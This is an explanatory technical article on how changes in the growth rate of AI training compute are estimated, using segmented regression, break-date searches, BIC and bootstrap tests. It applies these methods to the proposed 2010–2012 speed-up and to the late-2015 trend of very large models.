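# Segmented regression and trend breaks in AI training-compute data

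## How is a change in the growth rate of training compute estimated?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. FLOP here is a count, not a speed. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fits well-known systems with a trend line that starts at around 10^4 FLOP in the early 1950s. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of training-compute estimates, puts Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

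Numbers with that range fit on a graph only if the vertical axis is logarithmic, with each step up representing a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. Researchers have proposed three changes in the record: a speed-up around 2010 to 2012, a separate line of very large models from late 2015, and a slowdown among the largest models around 2018.

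Sevilla and colleagues chose their break dates by judgement and then fitted lines to the data between them. Two later analyses, from 2023 and 2024, fitted models with a break and compared them statistically with a single straight line.

### Estimating the compute of one model

Many papers do not state how much compute a model took, so analysts have to work it out. Most follow two methods that the AI developer OpenAI set out in *AI and Compute* (2018, extended in 2019). The first counts operations:

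FLOP = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network produces an output, and the backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how to adjust the network and which costs about twice as much again. The second method starts from the hardware:

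FLOP = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs) and 17% for ordinary processors, based on its own experience.

Both methods can be applied to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image for a forward pass and trained on 1.2 million images, 90 times over. Counting two operations per multiply-add, and tripling the total to include the backward pass, gives a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which OpenAI reports as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) For the hardware method, training took five to six days on two GPUs, according to AlexNet's paper. Two chips at 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, running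 for 5.5 days at 33% utilisation, give 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two estimates differ by 7%, which is closer than usual. For Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project that trained 12,800 small networks, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from the hardware. OpenAI said it aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3 (0.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude), and only within an order of magnitude for systems before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues used the same methods. They included only the final training run, not the trial runs that developers use to choose settings, because papers often do not report those.

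Random errors in the compute estimates widen the scatter around a trend line without biasing its slope, but an error that drifts over time does bias the slope. For example, if true utilisation rose from 20% to 40% over ten years while the analyst assumed 33% throughout, the estimated slope would be too low by 0.03 OOM per year, which is small compared with the slopes discussed here.

### Slope, yearly factor and doubling time

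A log-linear fit is a straight line through the logarithm of compute, plotted against publication date:

y = a + bt

Here y is log10 of training compute, t is the date in years, a is the level at t = 0 and b is the slope in OOM per year. Least squares finds the a and b that minimise the residual sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year, and its doubling time in months is 12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.61 / b.

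| Slope (OOM per year) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| 0.30 | 2 times | 12 months |
| 0.60 | 4 times | 6.0 months |
| 0.70 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| 1.06 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |

The bottom row is OpenAI's well-known figure for the years after 2012. Authors often round published slopes to one decimal, so a slope printed as 0.2 could stand for any doubling time between about 14 and 24 months. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, print 0.2 beside a doubling time of 21.3 months. The doubling time is therefore safer to use in later calculations.

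### Models with a break

The simplest way to let growth change is to add one term to the line:

y = a + bt + d · max(0, t − τ)

The new term is zero until the break date τ (tau) and then grows in proportion to the time since τ. In this kinked fit, the slope is b before τ and b + d after it, and the two segments meet at τ. Epoch AI labels the fit "discrete acceleration" in its tables, even where d is negative and growth slows.

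A discontinuous fit drops the requirement that the segments meet:

y = a₁ + b₁t before τ, and y = a₂ + b₂t from τ onwards

This model lets the level jump at the break, as well as letting the slope change. Splitting the data at a date and running a separate regression on each side, as Sevilla and colleagues did, is the same as using this model with τ fixed in advance. Choosing between a kink and a jump is partly a claim about what caused the change. A kink suits a gradual cause, such as budgets that start to grow faster, while a jump suits a sudden one, such as the arrival of firms that spend a hundred times more than anybody before them. Allowing a jump also makes the fit more sensitive to a few odd points near the break.

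### Finding the break date

Once τ is fixed, either model is an ordinary linear regression, so the usual procedure is to refit the model at each admissible date and keep the date that gives the smallest residual sum of squares. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), a review of the econometric literature, treats this as the standard estimator. Dates near either end of the sample are not admissible, because a line through only two or three points fits them almost perfectly whatever their values. Epoch AI required at least ten AI models in each segment, and econometricians commonly leave out the first and last 15% of the sample.

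Muggeo (2003), in *Estimating regression models with unknown break-points*, proposed a way to fit kinked trends without a grid search. The method starts from a guess at τ, fits a linear model that allows a gap between the two segments at τ, uses the size of the gap to move τ, and repeats until the gap closes. It is fast but can stop at a date that is only a local optimum, and Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, the guide to the accompanying software, recommends trying several starting guesses.

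A search for a break date always returns one, even when there is no break. A useful check is to plot the residual sum of squares against the candidate date. Hansen's lectures *Structural Breaks* (2012) give two examples from US economic data. For the volatility of GDP growth, the plot is a sharp V with its lowest point in 1983. For a regression that forecasts GDP growth, the lowest point is at the end of 1980, but the curve around it is nearly flat, as it would be with a weak break or none.

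Uncertainty about the date of a break is also harder to quantify than uncertainty about a slope. For the forecasting regression, Hansen got a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982 with one standard method and 1981 to 2011 with another. Casini and Perron explain that such results conflict because, when a break is small, the first method's intervals contain the true date less often than they should, while the second method's can cover the whole sample.

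Analysts can also choose the break date by judgement. OpenAI read four "eras" off its graph by eye. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of deep learning, then checked that starting in 2012 would barely change their slopes. Taking a date from outside the data is legitimate and avoids the statistical trouble described below. But it gives no measure of how much better that date fits than nearby ones, and the slopes estimated on either side are conditional on the date being right. Picking a date after looking at the plot is also a search, and nobody can correct for it because there is no record of the rejected dates.

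### Deciding whether the break is worth having

A model with a break will nearly always fit better than a straight line, because it has more parameters to adjust. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for them. For fits of this kind it is

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, RSS the residual sum of squares and k the number of parameters: two for the line, four for the kink, five for the discontinuous fit. The lower score wins. If both models seemed equally likely beforehand, a gap of 10 corresponds very roughly to odds of 150 to 1. One weakness is that the formula charges for τ as for any other parameter, although a free search over dates usually improves the fit by more than one ordinary parameter would.

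An invented example shows what BIC can and cannot detect. Compute grows by 0.8 OOM per year for four years and then by 0.5 OOM per year for another four, so the nine yearly observations, measured relative to the first, are 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 3.7, 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2. The kinked model fits these points exactly. The best single line has a slope of 0.65 and runs 0.33 OOM below the middle point and 0.27 OOM above the two end points. Its residual sum of squares is 0.35, even without noise.

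Real estimates scatter around the true trend. If the typical scatter is 0.1 OOM, the expected residual sum of squares is about 0.42 for the line (0.35 from the misfit and 7 × 0.01 from noise) and about 0.05 for the kink. BIC then favours the kink by 9 × ln(0.42 / 0.05) − 2 × ln(9), or roughly 15. With a scatter of 0.5 OOM, the two sums are about 2.10 and 1.25, and the kink's advantage falls to roughly zero. The same break is present in both cases, but nine points are too few to show it when the scatter is this large. A scatter of 0.5 OOM is plausible, since it is about a factor of three, the outer edge of OpenAI's stated accuracy for a single system, and any real differences between systems would add to it.

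The choice between a straight line and a kinked one affects extrapolations even when the data are insufficient to tell which is right. Four years after the last observation, the two noise-free trends differ by about 0.9 OOM, a factor of seven.

Cross-validation measures more directly how well each model predicts points left out of the fit. Epoch AI used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fitted each model to nine, predicted the tenth, repeated this for every part, and averaged the squared errors. The two criteria can favor different models. When this happened for Google DeepMind's largest models, Epoch AI kept the straight line.

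Neither score gives a range for the slopes or the break date, so analysts use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the model to this sample, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 90 or 95% of the results. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 in each round, so that their intervals would reflect measurement error as well. If the break date is uncertain, each round must estimate it again, or the intervals for the slopes will be too narrow.

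Epoch AI also reports the share of resamples in which a fit with a break has a better BIC score than one without. A high share shows that the result does not depend on a few AI models. It does not measure how often chance alone would produce such a bend, because if the original data bend by accident, most resamples will bend too.

### Testing a date that somebody searched for

The classic test for a break is older than any of this. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, showed how to test whether a further batch of observations belongs to the same regression as the first. In its usual form the test compares one line with two and computes

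F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / q] / [RSS of two lines / (n − k)]

where q is the number of extra coefficients and k the total number in the two lines. A large F means that splitting the data removes a lot of error. Standard tables then tell the analyst how often chance would produce an F that large, provided that the date was fixed before anyone saw the data. Even then the result needs care. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, point out that a significant result at the chosen date may reflect a change at some other date.

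If the date came out of a search, the standard tables no longer apply, for two connected reasons. First, the largest F among many candidate dates is more likely to be large by chance than any single F. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap heavily, so the true inflation is smaller, but it is still serious. The second reason is more basic: if growth never changed, d is zero and τ drops out of the equation, so every value of τ fits the data equally well. The usual theory assumes that each parameter has a true value for its estimate to approach, but in this case τ has none. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, traced the non-standard behaviour of these tests to this fact and derived the distributions that apply instead. For kinked fits,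 Muggeo puts the false-alarm rate at three to five times the nominal rate when the problem is ignored, or 15 to 25% for a test at the 5% level.

In Hansen's forecasting regression, the evidence for a break depends heavily on how the p-value is calculated. The largest test statistic over all dates was 27, with seven coefficients free to change. The ordinary chi-squared distribution, which treats the break date as known in advance, gives a p-value of about 0.0003. Andrews's distribution, which accounts for the search over dates, gives 0.008. Both are large-sample approximations, and when Hansen replaced them with a bootstrap, the p-value rose to 0.106, which most people would not consider evidence of a break. Hansen had about fifty years of quarterly data, whereas Sevilla and colleagues had 19 systems from before 2010.

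Unlike the bootstrap above, this one tests whether there is a break at all. The analyst fits a straight line with no break, then builds artificial series by adding the residuals back onto it, either reshuffled or with their signs flipped at random. The analyst repeats the full search for a break date on each series. The p-value is the share of these series whose largest F statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data. Boldea and Hall recommend always using this bootstrap, even where tabulated critical values exist.

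Compute data may contain more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests for the number of breaks as well as their dates, testing no break against one, then one against two, and so on. In many regressions, an analyst can find the strongest break first and then look for others, but Casini and Perron cite a result that this method fails for breaks in a linear trend, which is the shape of a compute graph. An analyst who allows for only one break when the data have two may therefore get a date that matches neither.

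*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October that measures how efficiently AI models design research experiments, includes a careful single-break test. The test uses a multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. The statistical question is the same as for training compute, and Jaffe and Sherburn had data on fewer than twenty frontier models. They computed F at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The maximum was 26.5, on 11 December 2025. Of 3,000 artificial series without a break, fewer than one in a thousand had a maximum F that high. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it.

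Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same scan on a second series, the models' final scores regardless of computing time. The F statistic peaked on the same day, at 7.2. That value would be significant at about the 1% level in an ordinary F table, but the bootstrap gave p = 0.12, and they kept the single line.

They also searched for the break date again in every round when they computed intervals. The break fell on 11 December in only 48% of rounds and mostly moved to nearby releases in the others. The 95% interval for the later doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months, and holding the date fixed would have narrowed it to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The test rejects constant growth, but does not show that the change was sudden. The points lay below the single line in the middle of the period and above it at both ends, and a growth rate that rose smoothly would produce the same pattern.

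## Did growth speed up around 2010 or 2012?

The best-known growth rate for training compute comes from fifteen systems. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted them from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that DeepMind published in late 2017. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold rise. The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records, but only the rounding changed, since the chart's caption already gave 3.43.

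The 300,000-fold figure depends on AlphaGo Zero. It implies that the system used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, only 1,400 times as much as AlexNet. Growth is still fast without AlphaGo Zero. Google's translation system of September 2016 used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, 14,000 times as much as AlexNet, and those two systems alone give a doubling time of 3.5 months.

OpenAI also divided the graph into four periods. Before 2012, few people used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and at most 0.1 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were faster, and reached 10 petaflop/s-days, but splitting the data across still more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, much larger batches, automated searches over network designs and specialised chips made larger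 runs possible. OpenAI drew a single line through all fifteen points and did not fit a separate slope to each period.

None of the fifteen systems is older than 2012, so the 2018 data could not show that growth had sped up. The evidence came in the 2019 addendum, where OpenAI added eleven older systems, the earliest being the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. Compute in these systems doubled about every two years until 2012, and OpenAI concluded that the record contained "two distinct eras". The dividing date, 2012, was the first year of the original sample, not an estimate.

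The older line also rests on few data points. After the perceptron, the next system is NETtalk, a program from the late 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. With no data points in the almost thirty years between them, the graph could hardly have shown the effect of an "AI winter", or funding collapse, in the 1970s, though OpenAI remarked that these winters had little effect on compute.

### The same change in a larger dataset

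Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 117 systems, after removing a few with unusually low compute. They split the data at the start of 2010 and fitted a line to each part, then did the same at the start of 2012.

| Split at the start of | Systems before | Doubling time before (95% interval) | Systems after | Doubling time after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) |
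| 2012 | 26 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 91 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) |

The later rate is slower than OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months mainly because it covers more years and a different mix of large and ordinary systems. Epoch AI's current estimate is that compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, which is again a doubling every 5.6 months.

The earlier rate is best taken from the paper's two tables of results, which both give a doubling time of 21.3 months. The abstract gives 20 months and the conclusion 18. (The tables disagree slightly on the interval, which one lists as 16.2 to 31.3, perhaps because each bootstrap run draws different samples.) All three figures fall within either interval, but the differences between them add up over a long period. Between 1952 and 2010, doubling every 18 months produces about 60 times more growth than doubling every 21.3 months.

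Moving the split by two years barely changes the slopes, because only seven systems switch sides and a line's slope depends mostly on the points far from its middle, which stay on the same side. Sevilla and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that their growth rates are robust, but it does not show when growth changed. Locating the break would require comparing the total error at many candidate dates, and the paper does not include that comparison. The intervals in the table were also calculated with each date fixed, so they leave out uncertainty about when the break happened.

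The published trend lines favour a break in 2010 or a little earlier over one in 2012. If growth changed but the level did not jump, the earlier and later lines should meet at the break. With the 2010 split, the later line is about five times as high as the earlier one at the start of 2010, and with the 2012 split the gap is about eightfold. Extended backwards, the lines cross in 2008 or 2009 with the 2010 split and around 2010 with the 2012 split. This evidence is weak because the inputs are rounded and a proper kinked fit would re-estimate both slopes.

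### The historical case for 2010

Many histories of deep learning start with AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in September 2012 by a wide margin. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also titled *AI and Compute*, date the speed-up to AlexNet. They say that it sparked interest in deep learning and that the compute demands of top models then began to climb. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, arguing that little about AlexNet was new.

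Researchers had explained how to use GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and were training convolutional networks, like AlexNet, on them by 2006. In 2009 Raina and colleagues used GPUs for a network with 100 million parameters. Before AlexNet, Cireşan and colleagues had also built networks with up to nine hidden layers, one more than AlexNet by the same count, and in 2010 and 2011 they beat earlier results on handwritten digits by a large margin. Mikolov and colleagues also beat earlier results by a large margin in 2010, on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

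The other part of the argument concerns speech recognition. Deng, Yu and Hinton ran a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and by 2012 four leading speech laboratories had published a joint paper in favour of the approach. Sevilla and colleagues infer that opinion in the field shifted towards deep learning between those dates, before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

Sevilla and colleagues did not choose this date independently of the data, since they had seen their own graph and knew of OpenAI's date. More importantly, their evidence shows when a method arrived, but the question is when developers started to multiply the compute they used for it. The GPU experiments of 2005 and 2006 show that years can pass between the two. A supporter of 2012 can accept every precedent on the list and still hold that AlexNet persuaded people to use more compute.

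The two teams even disagree about when GPUs became common in machine learning. OpenAI describes their use as uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues describe it as already common for large models in 2010. In a summary of their paper, Sevilla and colleagues put the start of the era "somewhere between 2010 and 2012", and the history doesn't support a much more precise date.

The compute estimates from those years are evidence against AlexNet as the starting point, because the rise was well under way before the contest. Epoch AI's table lists five systems from 2010, with a median of 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. The median is 2.6 × 10^16 for the five systems from 2011 and 2.9 × 10^17 for the eight from 2012. The median therefore rose about 240-fold in two years, compared with about 20-fold for a 5.6-month doubling time. An image-recognition network from July 2012 also used slightly more compute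 than AlexNet.

These medians depend heavily on which systems are included, though. Four of the five systems from 2011 came from one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, and three of those from 2012 are versions of a single method. The median fell back to about 8 × 10^16 in 2013. A jump in level between 2010 and 2012, followed by steadier growth, would fit these numbers at least as well as a change of slope on a particular day.

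### How secure is the speed-up itself?

Growth clearly sped up, but the date is uncertain. The earlier trend line ends at 2 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010. If compute had always doubled every 5.6 months, a training run in 1987 would have needed less than one operation. Growth must therefore have been slower for much of the earlier period, even if some individual estimates are wrong.

Training compute grew by about 0.17 OOM per year before the break and 0.64 after it. The difference is roughly ten times the standard error implied by the published intervals, which is easily large enough to support a speedup even though people chose the break date after seeing the data.

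Errors in the early compute estimates have little effect on the slope. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of two in their bootstrap, which looks optimistic for old systems, given that OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude when estimating systems from before 2012. But because the early systems span 58 years, even independent errors of a factor of ten would add less than 0.02 OOM per year to the uncertainty in the slope.

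Selection is a more serious worry because it could create a break by itself. If the old systems were typical of their time and the new ones were the largest of theirs, the fitted line would steepen even if growth had not sped up. OpenAI chose systems that "used a lot of compute for their time". It left out of the fit the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. The Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, less than VGG, an image network from 2014.

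Sevilla and colleagues applied broader criteria to both periods, such as more than 1,000 citations or historical importance, but relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They expect that a larger sample would include more low-compute, little-cited experiments, mostly recent ones. They think this would slightly lengthen the early doubling time and shorten the later one, widening the gap between them.

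Sevilla and colleagues also analyzed only the record-setting systems, those that used more compute than any before them. This makes the result depend much less on which lower-compute papers happen to be in the database. The doubling time was 19.9 months before 2009 (14.4 to 30.4) and 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 (3.1 to 11.9). Growth is still faster in the later period, but with ten systems in one group and seven in the other, the intervals nearly touch. The later line also starts on the order of a hundred times higher than the earlier one, which again looks more like a jump in level than a change in slope. Sevilla and colleagues caution against relying on records, since a few unusually large projects can dominate them.

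### A break or a curve?

A slow period followed by a fast one can be described by a smooth curve as well as by two straight lines. In 2024 Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth had been accelerating smoothly all along, and promised to investigate. Its fits with a break or a curve begin in 2010, so they cannot show whether it had. No later study appears to have estimated the date of this break or fitted a smooth curve to the whole record. The two-line account has meanwhile become standard. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), for example, gives a doubling time of roughly two years from 1950 to 2010 and six months since.

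The simplest smooth curve adds a squared term to the straight line, so that the slope rises by the same amount every year. To average 0.17 OOM per year before 2010 and 0.64 afterwards, the slope would have to rise by roughly 0.014 a year. Extended backwards, the curve would have a negative slope until the late 1960s, which would mean that training runs shrank through the first years of the field, and that is hard to believe.

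Hyperbolic growth avoids this problem. Here the slope follows

slope = k / (T − t)

so that it stays positive throughout but climbs without limit as t approaches some date T. Matching the same two averages puts T around 2027 or 2028. The doubling time should then have averaged about 7.7 months from 2010 to 2016 and 4.4 months from 2016 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues found 5.3 months in the first of these periods (3.9 to 8.5) and 6.7 in the second (4.9 to 10.0). The first prediction is within the interval and the second just outside it, and the observed change is in the wrong direction. This counts against a single hyperbola for the whole record, though not decisively.

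A gradual shift from one steady growth rate to another is much harder to rule out. It could have taken about five years, as GPUs, software and confidence in deep learning spread between laboratories. The data cannot distinguish this from a sharp break, because there are 18 systems between 2010 and 2012 and compute varies more than a hundredfold within a single year. Whether the change was gradual or sharp makes little difference to estimates of growth since 2012.

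The answer matters more for forecasts that treat the slow rate as normal and expect the field to return to it. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* assumed that fast growth would last another 8 to 18 years and then revert to Moore's law. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast uses comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. On Epoch's assumption, and with no allowance for better algorithms, compute would pass the median requirement in Cotra's forecast in about 2046 (95% interval 2039 to 2060). A sensible reason to expect such a reversion is that developers whose budgets stop growing can gain compute only from better chips. The 19 systems from before 2010 add little to this argument about budgets.

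## Did a separate trend of very large models begin in late 2015?

Three analyses of much the same data give very different growth rates for training compute after 2012. OpenAI found that compute doubled every 3.4 months up to the end of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues, with data to early 2022, found a doubling time of 5.7 months. They summarise a third analysis, Lyzhov (2021), as finding a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. They proposed to reconcile the three results by separating recent ordinary models from a line of very large ones that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

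### The trend that stopped

Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model and the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Staying on the old trend line would have required a run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

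A comparison of record runs depends on a handful of estimates, and those for AlphaStar differ by a factor of 40. AlphaStar is a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and it was trained through a league of agents playing one another. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly on OpenAI's trend, assumed 600 agents, each training for 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips at 50% utilisation. Lyzhov replied in the comments that the 14 days covered the whole league, not each agent, and used figures from DeepMind's later paper to get 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 12 agents, 44 days, 32 TPUs each and an assumed 33% utilisation. That calculation had used the speed of a TPU board, which carries several chips, for every single chip, and correcting this lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Growth had continued if the highest estimate is right, but the lowest would mean that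 AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

Lohn and Musser estimated what it would cost to sustain the 3.4-month doubling time. On the day of GPT-3's release, the trend line was at about 20,000 petaflop/s-days, while GPT-3 had used about 3,600, a shortfall of only eight months at that rate of growth. By the end of 2021, the trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million, and in June 2026 a single run would cost more than the US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

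They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not broken already, and they were right. Extended to July 2025, their line reaches about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, used a thousandth of that compute, and a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. But an unaffordable extrapolation shows only that growth has to slow eventually, not when the slowdown began or whether OpenAI's rate had ever described the field as a whole.

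### Two groups of models

According to Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models continued on the same trend after 2015, while large corporations with bigger budgets started a second trend of models trained with much more compute. In their main results, training compute doubled every 5.7 months for 72 regular-scale models from 2010 to 2022 (95% interval 4.3 to 9.0) and every 9.9 months for 16 large-scale models from September 2015 (7.7 to 17.1). The intervals overlap, and Sevilla and colleagues say the slower growth of the large-scale models may be noise.

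The two trend lines cover the same years, and the analyst has to decide which one each model belongs to, so this is not a break like a kinked or discontinuous fit. "Late 2015" is the date of the earliest model in the group of very large models, not an estimated break date.

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by looking at the graph, then set a numerical rule to match. Under this rule, a model counts as large-scale if its log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models released within about two years of it. They then tried two looser thresholds on the data from 2016 to 2022.

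| Threshold (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (95% interval) | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 months |

The doubling times barely change, but this is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the same 20 models appear in all three nested groups. More importantly, the procedure sorts models by compute and then compares the compute of the resulting groups, which would produce two separate bands even if there were only one trend.

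Suppose all models scatter around a single rising line in a bell curve. About 22% of them will lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the line. Those models will average 1.3 standard deviations above it and the others 0.4 below, a gap of 1.7. Judging from the published slope and goodness of fit, the standard deviation around a single line from 2016 to 2022 is a little over one order of magnitude. Splitting the models at that threshold would therefore put about two orders of magnitude between the groups, even if there were only one trend. The paper gives the actual gap as 10- to 100-fold in one place and two to three orders of magnitude in another. The gap is therefore not evidence for two real groups, though this calculation does not refute them, because two real groups would also produce wide scatter.

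The number of models near the threshold is more informative. If there were two distinct groups, few models should fall on the border between them. Of the 83 models, 20 (24%) pass the 0.76 threshold, close to the 22% expected from a single bell curve. Another 12 lie just below the threshold, between 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as expected from a bell curve. Sevilla and colleagues list 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group.

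The two lines also converge. In the fits that start in 2016, the large-scale line begins about 1,300 times above the regular-scale line and ends about 30 times above it in 2022. At those rates, they would meet in about 2027. Large-scale models are by definition well above the average, so the lines cannot meet, and at least one of the slopes had to change.

### Why the whole is slower than either part

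Sevilla and colleagues estimated a different growth rate from OpenAI's. To find out why, they refitted their own data over the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, and over the years since.

| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 1 × 10^16 to 1 × 10^21 |
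| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) | 5 × 10^19 to 1 × 10^23 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 |

The doubling time for OpenAI's period, 3.7 months, is close to OpenAI's 3.4, although it comes from twice as many systems. The two teams therefore agree about the years they both cover. Oddly, the bottom row shows slower growth over the whole span than in either part, when one would expect a rate between the two.

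The last column shows why. The earlier line ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. Separate regressions need not meet, so together they describe fast growth, a sudden 95% fall, and then fast growth again. A single line can only represent the fall with a lower slope. The midpoint of the earlier line is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP in May 2015, and the midpoint of the later one is about 2 × 10^21 in January 2020. A single line has to pass near both midpoints, and getting from one to the other takes a doubling every 5.9 months.

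The twentyfold fall in December 2017 most likely appears because the split comes just after a series of exceptionally large Go systems. Those systems pull up the end of the earlier line and make it steeper, while the later line starts from a more ordinary mix of models. Developers did not actually cut their training runs by that much.

The trend lines join much more smoothly when the data are split at the start of 2016. Training compute doubles every 5.3 months across the 20 models from before the split, and their line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. It doubles every 5.9 months across the 60 regular-scale models from after the split, and their line starts at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues see this continuity as a reason to believe that the large models form a separate trend. But part of the continuity comes from leaving the largest models out of the later fit, which lowers its line by just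 enough to close the gap. When all 79 later models are included, the line starts at 10^19 FLOP, about three times too high to meet the earlier one.

They also say that either the difference in period or the separation of large models would be enough to explain the discrepancy with OpenAI. The difference in period is enough, but the separation explains only part of the discrepancy. Over OpenAI's years, removing the large models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which is about half of the change in slope needed to reach 5.7 months.

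As in the full dataset, training compute in the large-scale group grows more slowly over the whole period than in either part of it. It doubles every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero and every 8.7 months afterwards, but every 10.7 months overall, because the fitted line drops from 3 × 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP at the break. The slow growth of the "large-scale trend" therefore depends heavily on a few Go systems near its beginning.

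### The AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind followed it with a larger version, AlphaGo Lee, in early 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi that December.

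Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) explains that most of the compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero went into simulating games to learn from. AlphaZero, for example, used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. Language models learn mostly from existing text, so their developers did not need comparable compute to generate data. Rahman, Owen and You's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) describes the two AlphaGo models as more than ten times larger than any model before them. The next model of similar size was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, and their dataset contains no later game-playing system on that scale.

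Sevilla and colleagues tested how much these two systems affect the trend in record-setting models. With both included, seven records from 2016 to 2022 give a doubling time of 8.5 months (2.3 to 19.3), though the accompanying text says one year. Without them there are nine records, because several later models that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now count. The doubling time falls to 7.5 months, and the share of variance explained by the fitted line rises from 66% to 93%. The doubling time for records before 2016 was 7.2 months, so this series shows no clear slowdown.

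The level of the records did jump. The line for the earlier records ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and the line for the later ones starts at 10^21, about 300 times higher, even with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded. This is the best evidence in the paper that something changed in late 2015, because whether a model set a record is not a matter of judgement.

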